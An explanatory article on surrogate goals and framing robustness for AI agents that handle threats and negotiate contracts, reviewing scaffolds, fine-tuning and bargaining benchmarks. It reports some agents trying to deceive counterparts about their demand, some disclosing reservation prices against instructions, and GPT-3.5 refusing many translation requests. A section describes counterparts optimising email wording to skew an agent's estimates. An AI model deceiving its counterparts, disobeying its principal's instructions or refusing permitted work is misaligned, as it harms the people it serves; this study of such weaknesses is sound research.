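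The model has to recommend whether to give in to a threat. The basic prompt tells it to maximise the user's expected utility, to give in to highly effective threats and to ignore threats that do the user no harm, with examples of each. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario and asked again when a model refused to answer. The model reasoned in writing before answering in some runs and answered directly in others.

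### Four methods

1. **A single prompt.** Extra instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to treat a threatener burning $1,000 exactly like one spending $1,000 on harming the user. They include 21 short texts, each labelled to show whether it contains a surrogate threat, but no complete example of a response. The right response depends on the model. For a model that gives in to some threat 25% of the time, the prompt might have to show one concession and three refusals to that same threat, and a different mix for another model.
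2. **Detect, translate, respond.** This is a scaffold, ordinary code that calls the model up to three times. The first call works through a checklist: whether there is a coercive threat, whether it involves burning banknotes, and whether the money belongs to the threatener. If all three answers are yes, the second call rewrites the message with a more ordinary threat that costs the threatener the same, and leaves the rest alone. The third call responds to the rewritten message using only the basic prompt. If the first call finds no surrogate threat, the code skips the second and passes on the original message.
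3. **The same scaffold with a fine-tuned translator.** The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 71 pairs of surrogate and default threats, so that it outputs the default threat when it sees the surrogate one. They kept the other 30 scenarios for testing.
4. **End-to-end fine-tuning.** The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios to respond to surrogate threats directly, and tested it on the remaining 32.

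One of the translator's worked examples illustrates the scaffold's second step. A bestselling author threatens to burn $500,000 unless the publisher adds $300,000 to the books' promotion budget. In the rewritten version, the author threatens to leave the publisher, which would also cost the author $500,000.

Strictly speaking, the scaffold only imitates a surrogate goal, which DiGiovanni defines as a change to an agent's preferences. The call that makes the decision doesn't mention surrogate goals, so the model doesn't gain a new preference. The scaffold aims for concession equivalence, which DiGiovanni says can deflect threats without any broad change in preferences.

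### Why the steps run in separate contexts

If a model detected, translated and responded in one long answer, it would still see the original threat, and the explanation of why the threat is harmless, when it decided how to respond. Using a separate context for each step removes both. If detection and translation are perfect, the third call, which chooses the response, receives the same kind of input as it would for a default threat, so its choice probabilities must be the same. This is the same argument as for canonical forms, with an ordinary threat in place of a payoff table.

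The guarantee weakens in proportion to the errors in the first two steps. When the detector misses a surrogate threat, the third call receives it with instructions to ignore harmless threats, so the model will probably refuse. If the model would give in to the default threat 60% of the time and the detector misses one surrogate threat in ten, the rate of giving in to surrogate threats falls to 54%. To keep the gap within 3 points, the detector must miss at most one in twenty.

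Oesterheld and colleagues didn't test the three steps within a single context, so their results can't show how much of the scaffold's advantage comes from keeping the steps in separate contexts and how much from splitting the task into easier parts.

### Three sources of training data

In principle, fine-tuning could match probabilities directly, by measuring how often the original model gives in to a default threat and adjusting the weights until the tuned model gives in to the surrogate threat equally often. But developers of closed models usually don't expose those probabilities, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted only pairs of prompts and answers. A model that reasons in writing can also reach the same decision through countless different chains of reasoning, so even with full access nobody could add up their probabilities.

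The researchers therefore trained on sampled answers, including the written reasoning. They compared three sources:

- **The model's own answers.** GPT-3.5 answers the default threat, and each answer becomes a target for the surrogate threat. This amounts to bias-augmented consistency training with the default threat as the clean prompt.
- **GPT-4's answers to default threats.** The procedure is the same, but a stronger model writes the answers.
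- **GPT-4's answers to surrogate threats.** GPT-4 receives the single prompt described above, so its reasoning discusses the surrogate goal. The trained model receives that prompt too.

GPT-4 doesn't give in at the same rates as GPT-3.5, so the researchers discarded some of GPT-4's answers to match GPT-3.5's rates. Suppose GPT-4 gives in 8 times out of 20 in a scenario where GPT-3.5 gives in 20% of the time. Keeping all 12 refusals and 3 of the concessions leaves 15 answers, of which 20% are concessions. If the two models almost always disagree, few answers are left. The researchers also trimmed the datasets so that each source supplied the same number of answers.

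The training sets also included default threats, to keep the model's responses to them unchanged. They included pointless threats too, with refusals as the targets. One pass through the data worked best, because longer training caused overfitting. Training on bare yes-or-no answers worked poorly, possibly because of a fault in the fine-tuning service that the researchers couldn't diagnose.

### How closely the responses matched

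For each scenario, the researchers compared how often the modified model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the original model gave in to the default threat. They averaged the squared differences, correcting for sampling noise. Fine-tuning came closest to the original behaviour, followed closely by the three-step scaffold. The single prompt did much worse.

Oesterheld and colleagues found the gap between the single prompt and the scaffold across the language models they tested. Fine-tuning's narrow lead over the scaffold is less certain, because it doesn't come from a clean comparison on one model. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, the model with which the ordinary scaffold worked worst. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios had usable responses.

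The single prompt was also at a disadvantage because it conflicts with an example in the basic prompt. In that example, one agent threatens to waste its own resources on useless actions, and the prompt tells the model to ignore the threat because it does the other agent no harm. This is almost exactly a surrogate threat, so the single prompt contains both this advice and the opposite instruction, with a note that the new instruction takes priority. In the scaffold, the final call never has to resolve this conflict. Without that example, the single prompt might have done better, though the model would still have had the information that the threat is harmless.

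Training on GPT-3.5's own answers worked better across the measures than training on GPT-4's answers to default threats. The researchers had equalised the rates of giving in and the amount of data, so the difference probably comes from the written reasoning. With GPT-4's answers, GPT-3.5 had to learn another model's way of arguing as well as the new response. Irpan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in work on sycophancy.

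Surprisingly, the first two sources worked even though their target answers address a slightly different threat from the one in the prompt. A model trained on them is given a threat to burn money and learns to reason as if the threat were to spread rumours. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest it helped that the paired threats were similar, because the model had little to translate.

A further test used different kinds of scenario for training and testing. Carrying out the default threat would have been immoral in all 69 training scenarios, for instance because it involved lies or physical harm, but in none of the 32 test scenarios. The training data were GPT-4's answers to default threats. Oesterheld and colleagues draw no separate conclusion from this test in their discussion. Even a perfect score would be limited evidence of generalisation, because every test scenario still had money-burning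 as its surrogate threat and the same two possible answers. Yamin and colleagues made a harder change by leaving a whole class of framing out of training.

An average squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points if the gap is equal in every scenario. It could also come from a gap of 32 points in one scenario and none in 100 others. A designer relying on a method should therefore check the worst scenarios as well as the average.

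Even a 3-point difference in how often the agent concedes can affect whether a threatener cooperates. In the earlier example, Alice expects to gain $80 from a threat if Bob's agent concedes 60% of the time. If the agent concedes to the surrogate threat only 57% of the time, she expects to gain $71, so she does better to keep threatening to spend money on advertisements. DiGiovanni suggests compensating threateners by making the surrogate threat cost them less than the default threat it matches. In this example, the agent would have to respond to a threat to burn $79 as if it were a threat to spend $100 on advertisements. Alice would then expect to gain about $80 from either threat, and if the surrogate threat cost any less, she would have a reason to switch to it.

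### Side effects

A surrogate goal should change only how the agent responds to surrogate threats. Oesterheld and colleagues looked for changes in the agent's behavior in several other kinds of situation.

**Default threats.** Neither fine-tuning nor the scaffold detectably changed how models responded to ordinary threats. The single prompt changed these responses substantially, even though it includes an instruction to disregard the surrogate goal unless someone is threatening to burn money.

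The scaffold did not make models more likely to give in to pointless threats. The fine-tuned models also generally did well, though this is less impressive because their training included refusals of such threats. The effect of the single prompt varied by model. During development, some models gave in to pointless threats because they read "burning money" as a figure of speech for wasting it, so the researchers reworded the instructions.

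An agent that cares about burning money might try to prevent it everywhere, for instance by campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes as a protest. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-4 write thousands of scenarios in which nobody makes a threat, and kept 1,216 after filtering. In 266 of these, someone intends to burn money, most often as performance art. In the other 950, the money is at risk by accident. Some scenarios use "threaten" to mean "endanger", as when a bush fire threatens a house with cash inside. In each scenario, the agent can either act to save the money or do something else reasonable.

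| Method | Typical change in the probability of acting to save the money |
|---|---|
| Three-step scaffold | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| Single prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuned models | About 9 points |
| Single prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

These figures are square roots of average squared changes, so they give extra weight to scenarios where behaviour changed a lot. Oesterheld and colleagues consider the last figure unacceptable for most uses. They ran the fine-tuned models in this test with the single prompt, so some of the 9 points may come from the prompt rather than the training.

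The scaffold did better because its detector finds no threat in most of these messages. The model then answers the original message under its usual instructions, so the surrogate goal has no effect.

**Capabilities.** The researchers tested the models on 570 general knowledge, 350 mathematics and 164 programming questions. Fine-tuning and the scaffold had little or no effect. The single prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse, apparently because it refused more often, but left GPT-4's scores unchanged. Each model answered each question only once, so a loss of a point or two could have gone unnoticed.

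**Truthfulness and attitudes.** On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, only the single prompt lowered scores, and only for a few models. The researchers also asked the models whether they agreed with statements typical of 22 personas, such as a narcissist or someone who wants to influence the world. The scaffold left the answers unchanged, while the single prompt shifted them slightly and made GPT-4 refuse far more often.

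The evidence on attitudes is limited. The researchers sampled 2,200 statements but could use only the 197 that every combination of model and method had answered. None came from the wealth-seeking persona, which a goal about money is most likely to affect.

### The cost in model calls

The scaffold's better results come at the price of more calls:

| Method | Calls for an ordinary message | Calls for a surrogate threat | Preparation |
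|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 1 | 1 | Write the prompt |
| Three-step scaffold | 2 | 3 | Write two prompts |
| Scaffold with fine-tuned translator | 2 | 3 | Train on 71 pairs |
| End-to-end fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | Collect answers in 69 scenarios and train |

Most messages contain no surrogate threat, so the compute the scaffold uses depends mainly on the detector. If one message in a hundred contains such a threat, the scaffold needs 2.01 calls per message on average. The calls must run one after another, which also slows the agent. A smaller model could detect threats with less compute, provided it doesn't miss more of them.

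Fine-tuning takes more computation up front but less per message. Collecting 20 of a model's own answers to each default and pointless threat in 69 scenarios takes 2,760 calls. Each message then takes one call instead of two, so the savings offset the initial calls after about 2,760 messages, ignoring the training itself and differences in the length of calls. But the designer has to repeat the process whenever the underlying model changes, while the scaffold's prompts may still work.

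Testing any of the methods takes many model calls. Sampling 20 answers to each of the 101 surrogate threats takes 2,020 calls with a single prompt and about 6,060 with the scaffold.

### Translating to a familiar threat instead of a payoff table

The scaffold uses the default threat as the canonical form for a class with two members. The translator only has to replace one threat with the other and copy everything else, without estimating how much the rumours would harm David or how likely ScamCo is to follow through. Nobody has to choose an equilibrium, and the model decides from the kind of story it would normally see. This avoids the large shifts in behaviour that *GT-HarmBench* found when models saw bare tables instead of stories.

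But the translator has to supply a threat that fits the context, and it could supply different ones on different occasions, so the translated message isn't a fixed representative. If Alice threatens to burn $100, one translation might have her spend the money on advertisements and another on a lawsuit, and Bob's agent may well give in to these at different rates. The choice is easy in the example scenario because the context already mentions rumours and what they would cost ScamCo. But a real threatener who knows about the surrogate goal may never mention what she would otherwise have done. The translator would then have to guess, as it does when a dispute has no stated payoffs.

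The method also preserves any framing effect in the default threat. If a model gives in to polite threats more often than to hostile ones, it will do the same with surrogate threats. The dataset allows a threat's tone to vary from calm to aggressive and from subtle to obvious, but the reported results don't use this option. They also don't vary the size of the threat or include a threatener who argues that burning money should matter to the user. The experiment therefore shows that two of these methods can make an agent treat one pair of descriptions alike, but not that it would respond the same way to every wording of either description.

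### Other limits

The default behaviour in the experiment is partly artificial, because the researchers rewrote the basic prompt to get varied answers. They also revised their prompts after reading the models' reasoning. If they used the same 101 scenarios for this, the prompted methods may do somewhat worse on new ones.

Because the agent has only two possible answers, giving in to the translated threat means giving in to the original. If the agent could write to the police instead, the scaffold would need a fourth step to convert that response into one that fits the surrogate threat. The detector also recognises only one surrogate, a threatener burning its own banknotes. A designer who chose a different surrogate goal would have to write new prompts or collect new training data.

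The paper appeared in April 2026, but the fine-tuning dates from April 2024, and models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are now several generations old. There is no known replication on newer models. The closest later work is on a different question, whether models make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the organisation has begun to evaluate this, though limited capacity is slowing its progress. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a workflow for such evaluations.

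Newer models would probably refuse fewer translations and detect threats more reliably, which would help the scaffold. They might also follow the single prompt better, but that is harder to predict because the prompt requires a model to act on a goal it knows to be artificial. DiGiovanni's 2026 research agenda reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial context, though this is an informal impression rather than a measurement. The scaffold depends less on such reasoning because its final call involves only an ordinary threat.

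## Carrying the methods into open-ended negotiation

In the threat experiment, an agent read one message and chose between two answers. A negotiation over a supply contract can run for weeks, and it lacks four things that the methods so far have relied on:

1. **A fixed list of actions.** Either side can propose a term that nobody has mentioned before.
2. **Known payoffs.** Each side knows roughly what it wants but has to guess what the other would accept.
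3. **A known end.** A solver can work backwards from the last move, but a negotiator can usually send one more message.
4. **A neutral narrator.** Most of what the agent reads comes from people who gain if it reads them in a particular way.

### One contract over four messages

Suppose Ridgeway, a bicycle maker, buys 10,000 wheels a year from Castell and has an AI agent negotiate the contract renewal. Another supplier would charge $46 a wheel, so Ridgeway shouldn't pay Castell more than that. Castell's reservation price, the lowest price it would accept, could be anywhere from $36 to $46, and the agent treats every price in that range as equally likely.

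**Price alone.** At first the game has a single issue. If the agent offers *p* and Castell accepts any offer above its reservation price, the expected saving per wheel is

(46 − *p*) × (*p* − 36)/10

which is highest at $41. This calculation treats the offer as the last one, because nobody has fixed a last round.

**An inferred reservation price.** Castell turns down $41 and writes that, with aluminium so expensive, it would lose money on anything below $43. If the refusal rules out reservation prices below $41, the best next offer is $43.50. (The refusal doesn't strictly rule them out, because a supplier holding out for more might refuse a price it could accept.) If the agent also believes the claim about $43, the best offer is $44.50. The higher offer is better than the lower one only if the claim is more than 75% likely to be true. Based on the refusal alone, the likelihood is 60%, and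 the claim shouldn't raise it if the supplier would write the same thing whether or not it was true. An agent that believes the claim offers an extra $1 a wheel, or $10,000 a year.

**A new issue.** Castell then offers $43 a wheel if Ridgeway pays within 15 days instead of 60. The formal game has no such move, and a table that lists only prices would record the offer as $43 and omit the payment date. If Ridgeway borrows at 8% a year, paying 45 days earlier costs it about $0.42 a wheel. The agent has to get that interest rate from its principal. If early payment is worth $1.20 a wheel to Castell, the new term creates $0.78 a wheel for the firms to share, a gain that could not have been found by solving the original game.

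**A hinted threat.** The agent asks for a lower price, and Castell replies that it would be a pity if the spring deliveries slipped while the firms were still talking. Suppose late deliveries would cost Ridgeway $60,000 and agreeing to Castell's price would cost it $10,000. If Castell is making a threat, conceding prevents the delay, so the agent should concede if it thinks the probability that Castell would follow through is above 1/6. If Castell is describing a shortage at its factory, the price doesn't affect the chance of a delay, so conceding achieves nothing. The translator has to represent a threat as a move by Castell and a shortage as a move by chance. Castell's reply could mean either, so the agent should ask what might delay the deliveries before it decides.

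### How agents bargain when the rules are fixed

Much of the evidence on negotiating agents comes from games that supply what Ridgeway's agent lacks. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The seller could make each unit for 30 and the buyer could resell it for 60, but only the buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40. The two sides alternated offers for up to ten rounds and got nothing if they failed to agree. The prompts stated all the other facts, including how much each side lost by waiting.

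Liang and Xu compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is best given its beliefs, and players update those beliefs from each other's moves. In the main experiment, where each model bargained against a copy of itself, the agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the largest possible joint profit, before counting the cost of delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. They also divided the profit more evenly. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, it got 40% of the profit, compared with about 13% in the equilibrium. When the seller was much less patient, the buyer got 71%, compared with about 91% in the equilibrium.

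Players can bargain in different ways and still get similar results. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents in a game where groups of three traded coloured chips whose values were partly private. The Bayesian agents were programs that started from the known range of chip values and discarded any values that a player's acceptance or refusal contradicted. Each group contained only one kind of player.

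In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the greatest possible gain and language models up to 62%. But people proposed trades that looked fair, while GPT-4o made cautious offers that other copies of it usually accepted. The Bayesian agents achieved 74–80% across the versions of the game by making self-interested offers, many of which the other players refused. These agents had information that Ridgeway's agent lacks, namely the distribution of chip values and the exact number of proposals (nine), so the result is little evidence of how well a similar program would do for Ridgeway.

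Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, combined a language model with an optimiser in a game where two campers divide supplies. The language model asks about the partner's priorities and judges how cooperative to be. A linear program, which finds the best value of a weighted sum under given limits, then searches for offers that maximise

own score + (1 − λ) × partner's score

subject to a cap on the agent's own score. At λ = 1 the partner's score doesn't count, and at λ = 0 both scores count equally. The agent solves the program for several values of λ and of the cap, estimates how likely the partner is to accept each of the best offers, and chooses one using a list of nine negotiating tactics.

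In 100 simulated negotiations against GPT-4o, the agent averaged 24.31 points per completed deal, compared with 20.75 without the optimiser. But it walked away from 16% of the negotiations instead of 4%. When the averages include the negotiations it walked away from, they are 21.22 and 20.12, so most of the gain disappears. Against a partner instructed to be greedy, the agent walked away 85% of the time.

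ASTRA's classification of offers is less exposed to wording. It labels the partner's latest offer generous, neutral or greedy according to whether the partner's own score fell, stayed the same or rose since its previous offer, and calling an offer generous doesn't change that score. However, the language model infers the partner's priorities from the conversation and sets λ, so wording can still affect the result.

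These comparisons show how well agents bargain in a known game. They don't test framing robustness, because they don't vary the wording of the same game.

### Does the wording change the terms?

The benchmark TERMS-Bench comes closer. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models each negotiate a price 1,800 times against a simulated counterpart. A program draws the counterpart's reservation price, urgency and stance, and makes all the counterpart's decisions. GPT-5.2 then puts each decision into words but can't change it. In some versions the messages hint at the counterpart's stance, for instance by sounding conciliatory or applying pressure, while in others these hints are muted.

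All 13 models earned less when the messages contained informative clues. The average loss ranged from 0.9% to 6.3% of the gap between the two sides' reservation prices, and for nine models it was clearly different from zero. If that gap were $5 a wheel, a loss of 6.3% would cost Ridgeway $3,150 a year.

The clues carry information about the counterpart, so this isn't a test of payoff-equivalent framings. That makes the losses harder to excuse, because if the paired versions are otherwise identical, as the design intends, an agent that ignored the clues would do equally well in both, and one that used them properly could do better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that warm messages led the agents to concede too much. When they replaced the abstract goods with Amazon products that had a public reference price, the loss shrank for all 11 models they retested. This suggests that Ridgeway's agent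 would be less sensitive to Castell's tone if it could see the competing $46 quote.

The same experiments support letting code calculate the offer. None of the frontier models became more accurate about the counterpart's hidden traits over ten rounds. Giving the models the exact probabilities of those traits closed only 1% of the gap to the best possible play for Claude Opus 4.7, and 18% each for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. The open models that Sobotka and colleagues studied in repeated games also gained little from better information.

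Liang and Xu repeated their main experiment without messages, so the agents exchanged only numbers. This changes the channel rather than the frame, but it shows how much the messages affected the outcomes. The agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the share of possible profit captured fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. The division of profit didn't detectably change for five of the nine models, and it shifted in different directions for the other four. With GPT-5-mini on both sides, for example, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while for two Gemini models the seller's share rose.

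Background details can have a larger effect. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four small OpenAI models bargain over a house, with a seller's minimum of $225,000 and a buyer's maximum of $235,000. They varied each side's time pressure and alternatives, and ran every scenario with and without a description of the house and recent nearby sales. The description raised GPT-4.1-mini's median price by between $5,000 and about $8,800 in all six scenarios, at least half the $10,000 bargaining range. GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in five of the six scenarios with or without the description. The description didn't change either side's limits, but recent sales are evidence of a reasonable price, so GPT-4.1-mini's shift isn't purely a framing effect.

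An opening price can shift the result too. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* by Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), three older Gemini models paid an average of $5 to $15 more for a camera when the seller opened at $550 instead of $520. An opening offer is a move in the game and may reveal something about the seller's costs, so this comparison doesn't measure framing robustness either.

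Liang and Xu also cite Liu and Ning (2025), who found that changing the prompt's description of the roles and relationship changed how language models divided profit in a supply chain. This is the closest of these results to a framing effect on contract terms, though a relationship can also affect what each side expects from the other.

A small change would let TERMS-Bench test framing directly. The simulator could keep the same hidden traits and decisions, and have GPT-5.2 write each message in a friendly or hostile tone chosen at random. If the agent were told that the tone was random, any difference in agreed prices between the two tones beyond sampling noise would be a framing effect.

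### Agents bargaining over real goods

AI agents already negotiate real contracts and sales. Liang and Xu report that Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that Boeing and BP are among the large buyers using similar services. On Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, an agent called FishBargain haggles for individual sellers. In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents built on Claude traded employees' belongings without a human approving each step, and the more capable agents got better prices both as buyers and as sellers.

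These examples show that such negotiations happen, but not whether wording changes the terms. Liang and Xu cite them as evidence of how far companies have delegated bargaining, and do not compare prices under two wordings of the same offer. The result they report from Project Deal is about differences in capability.

Larger experiments have varied who writes the agents' instructions. Liang and Xu describe a competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues in which agents prompted by 286 people held 182,812 negotiations. Vaccaro's team had earlier found, according to Shah and colleagues, that agents that came across as warm reached agreement more often. Qian and colleagues report that in an experimental marketplace run by Imas and colleagues, results varied more when agents negotiated from people's prompts than when people negotiated with each other. How people word their prompts may explain part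 of these differences, but people also give their agents different goals and tactics, so neither study isolates the effect of wording.

### Counterparts who write for the translator

Even if a designer has measured how a translator reacts to ordinary emails, a counterpart can choose its words to exploit those reactions and turn random errors into a systematic loss. Suppose the translator's estimate of the lowest price Castell might accept varies with the wording of Castell's email, with a standard deviation of $0.50. For ordinary emails, the errors roughly cancel out. But if Castell has access to the same language model, it can write 20 versions of an email, run each through the model and send the one that gives the highest estimate. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that estimate will be about $0.93 too high on average. Under the formula above, the agent raises its offer by half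 the error, which costs Ridgeway about $4,700 a year if Castell accepts.

Agents already try to mislead each other in less elaborate ways. Liang and Xu classified the strategy behind each turn in their negotiations and found that high-demand buyers tried to pass as low-demand buyers in an average of 13.8% of their turns per negotiation. Neither their experiment nor TERMS-Bench let a counterpart search for the wording that would most distort a translator's output, so the size of that risk is unknown.

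The best response is to limit what the counterpart's words can change. Ridgeway's own payoffs should come from its standing instructions, as Bob's did. For estimates about Castell, the code can ignore everything except evidence that is hard to fake or easy to check, such as refused offers, delivery records and the published price of aluminium. If Castell made a claim without such evidence, the agent would ask for some and leave its offer unchanged.

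This rule makes the agent ignore some true claims. If Castell's reservation price is above $43 but Castell can't prove it, the agent will offer $43.50 instead of $44.50. The expected saving then falls from $0.75 to $0.42 a wheel, because Castell is more likely to refuse. Whether the protection is worth that loss depends on how often suppliers exaggerate. Before deployment, the designer should have a second model search for emails that raise the agent's offer without changing any facts, and should report the worst case as well as the average.

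### Putting the answer back into words

After the solver chooses $43.50, a language model still has to write the email. The model may reveal how much more Ridgeway could concede, or make a firm offer sound tentative. Shah and colleagues found that sellers built on three of their four models often disclosed their reservation prices early, despite instructions not to. A model may also fail to convey the move the solver selected, as Gemp and colleagues' scheduling experiment showed.

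Separate contexts help here too. The model that writes the email needs the $43.50 offer but not the $46 quote, and it can't leak the quote if the quote isn't in its context. Code can put the binding terms in a fixed form above the message, reject any message that contains a different figure, and have another model check that the text agrees with the terms.

Language models seem able to do that last check. Liang and Xu used GPT-4o-mini to extract the agreed terms from each conversation, then repeated the extraction on 300 negotiations with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results matched on whether there was a deal in all 300 negotiations, on the quantity in all 276 deals, and on the payment in all but one deal, where the contract gave a price per unit instead of the total. Extracting terms is much easier than inferring what an outcome is worth to somebody.

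An offer's tone can affect the counterpart even when its terms are accurate. An agent could keep its style the same across equivalent games by using one plain template for every offer. But it would lose any benefit from a warm style, and in Liang and Xu's experiment, removing the messages altogether lowered both agreement and joint profit. A fixed template with a polite explanation might preserve some of that benefit, but the designer would have to test it.

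### When the two sides formalise different games

The two sides' agents may translate the same dispute into different tables. Suppose Northgate's agent reads the neutral account of the patent dispute with Harlow and produces the correct table, while Harlow's agent reads the hostile account and produces a wrong one. Northgate's agent then files a third of the time, while Harlow's always files. Northgate's expected loss is about $167,000, compared with $33,000 if both agents had used the correct table. Harlow's expected loss is still $33,000, so Harlow has no financial reason to correct its agent's mistake.

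The two agents can reduce this risk by agreeing on the rules before they bargain. Ridgeway and Castell could exchange a list of the issues, the options for each, the deadline and what happens if talks fail. Their agents would formalise that list instead of the emails. Neither firm has to reveal its payoffs, which each would be tempted to misstate. But agreeing on the list is itself a negotiation, and whoever drafts it can leave out issues where the other side is strong.

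A shared description doesn't guarantee that agents will play alike, either. Liang and Xu gave both sides the same rules and had leading models from different companies bargain with each other. As the buyer, Gemini-3-Pro got 53.9% of the profit against a copy of itself but an average of 66.7% against the other two companies' models. Swapping two models' roles changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points, depending on the pair. An agent tested only against copies of itself may therefore do much better or worse against a different model.

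The main protection for safe Pareto improvements is to make each side's new instructions conditional, as in the demand game. Each side's code checks that the two formal games are the same and falls back to the original instructions if they differ. If the code detects a mismatch, the two sides lose the improvement, but nobody is worse off than before. An undetected mismatch can still do harm, for example if both sides sign the same list but understand "late delivery" differently.

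### Responses without an analogue

The scaffold for surrogate goals relied on a simple match between giving in to the default threat and giving in to the surrogate threat. Oesterheld and colleagues describe two cases where this match fails. In one, the target of a threatened advertising campaign can run a positive campaign of its own. In the other, the default threat draws in a third party whom the surrogate threat would not affect.

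A surrogate goal can hurt the principal if he could counter the default threat but not the surrogate one. Alice's advertisements would do Bob $300 of damage, and leaving the market would cost him $200. Suppose Bob could run a $50 counter-campaign of positive advertisements that would reduce the damage to $100. Refusing would then cost him at most $150, so his agent should refuse the default threat. But advertising would not offset burnt banknotes. If the agent still counts the burning as a $300 loss, it gives in to the surrogate threat and Bob loses $200. The surrogate goal therefore gives Alice a profitable threat that she would not otherwise have.

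A designer could fix this example by setting the surrogate loss at $150, the cost of refusing the default threat after Bob's best response. The agent would then refuse both threats. This works when the designer knows which countermeasures Bob has and how well they work. Choosing the right loss becomes harder if Bob's response develops over several steps, or if Alice can answer the positive campaign with another of her own.

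Third parties' reactions are harder to represent with a number. Suppose the attack on Bob's shop would also drive customers away from Carol's shop next door. Carol might retaliate against Alice, which would discourage the threat, or press Bob to give in. If Alice burns money instead, Carol has no reason to do either. The agent could respond as if Carol had been involved, but it would have to guess what she would have done. If her reaction would have determined the outcome, the designer has better reason to exclude such threats from the surrogate goal than to invent an equivalent.

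Another way to evaluate these cases, suggested by Oesterheld and colleagues, is to measure how much other agents can extract with surrogate threats and with default threats. For Bob, a tester could let the same threatening agent try each kind many times, with every response available, and compare its gains and Bob's losses between the two kinds. This avoids having to decide which reply to burnt banknotes corresponds to a positive advertisement. However, the result depends on the threatening agents in the test, and equal average gains could hide large differences between individual disputes.

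### Formalising only part of the negotiation

An agent can formalise just a bounded part of the negotiation in code, such as the price or its response to threats, and leave the rest to a language model. Liang and Xu say that systems such as Pactum's and Arkestro's already give their agents contract terms, permitted ranges and fallback rules.

**Limiting the price.** If the code lets the model agree to any price from $41 to $44, Castell's wording can change the price by at most $3 a wheel, or $30,000 a year. Within that range, the model may be as sensitive to wording as before. A narrower range reduces the possible loss but rules out more deals. If Castell's reservation price is equally likely to be anywhere from $41 to $46, a ceiling of $44 excludes 40% of the deals that would have been better than the other supplier's offer.

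Even when the code enforces a price ceiling, the model can also concede too much on other terms. Suppose it agrees to $43.50 but, after a friendly email, also agrees to pay on the day of the order instead of 60 days later. At 8% interest, this costs Ridgeway another $0.57 a wheel, raising the real price to $44.07. The contract passes a check on the price alone, even though the real price exceeds the ceiling. The limit should therefore apply to the total cost of all the terms that Ridgeway can value in money. If a proposed term, such as an exclusivity clause, can't be valued reliably, the agent should refer it to the principal.

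**Checking for losses.** Another small formal part is a program that calculates the principal's profit before the agent accepts a contract. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, one side accepted an expected loss in 36.2% of the negotiations between copies of GPT-4o-mini and 20.0% of those between copies of Qwen2.5-14B. The other seven models tested, which all reason before answering, had rates of at most 2.9%. In most of the deals with an expected loss, the buyer paid more than its expected revenue.

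Suppose demand is normally distributed with a mean of 80 units and a standard deviation of 10, and the buyer orders 80. It sells fewer than 80 when demand is low and can't sell more when demand is high, so it sells about 76 on average. At 60 a unit, its expected revenue is about 4,560. A model that makes this mistake multiplies 80 by 60, gets 4,800, and may agree to pay 4,700, for an expected loss of about 140. Code that calculates the expected revenue correctly protects the buyer however persuasive the seller is, as long as the demand figures don't come from the seller. The code also doesn't need the other side's payoffs, which an agent is least likely to know.

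**Handling threats separately.** The surrogate-goal scaffold formalises even less, since it replaces only the threat. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that with a surrogate goal, nobody has to judge whether Alice is likely to threaten Bob, or whether she ought to. If Bob instead paid her a fixed sum not to threaten him, he would have to estimate what she could otherwise expect to gain from him.

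In their scenarios, though, every threat was explicit. Ridgeway's agent might not recognize Castell's remark about the spring deliveries as a threat, and a threatener who wants deniability has a reason to hint. If the agent had a surrogate goal and its detector missed a hint about delaying deliveries, the agent would respond as it would have without the goal, so the goal would neither protect Ridgeway nor leave it worse off. Missing a hinted surrogate threat would be more serious, because the agent would probably dismiss it as harmless, and Castell would learn to threaten the deliveries instead.

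Each of these arrangements needs a way to choose which messages go to the formal part. If a language model chooses, it may treat a blunt demand as a threat and a polite version of the same demand as an ordinary request. The wording would then determine which procedure the agent uses, even if each procedure is robust on its own. The designer should therefore send the same demand in several tones and compare how often each version reaches the formal part and what final terms result.
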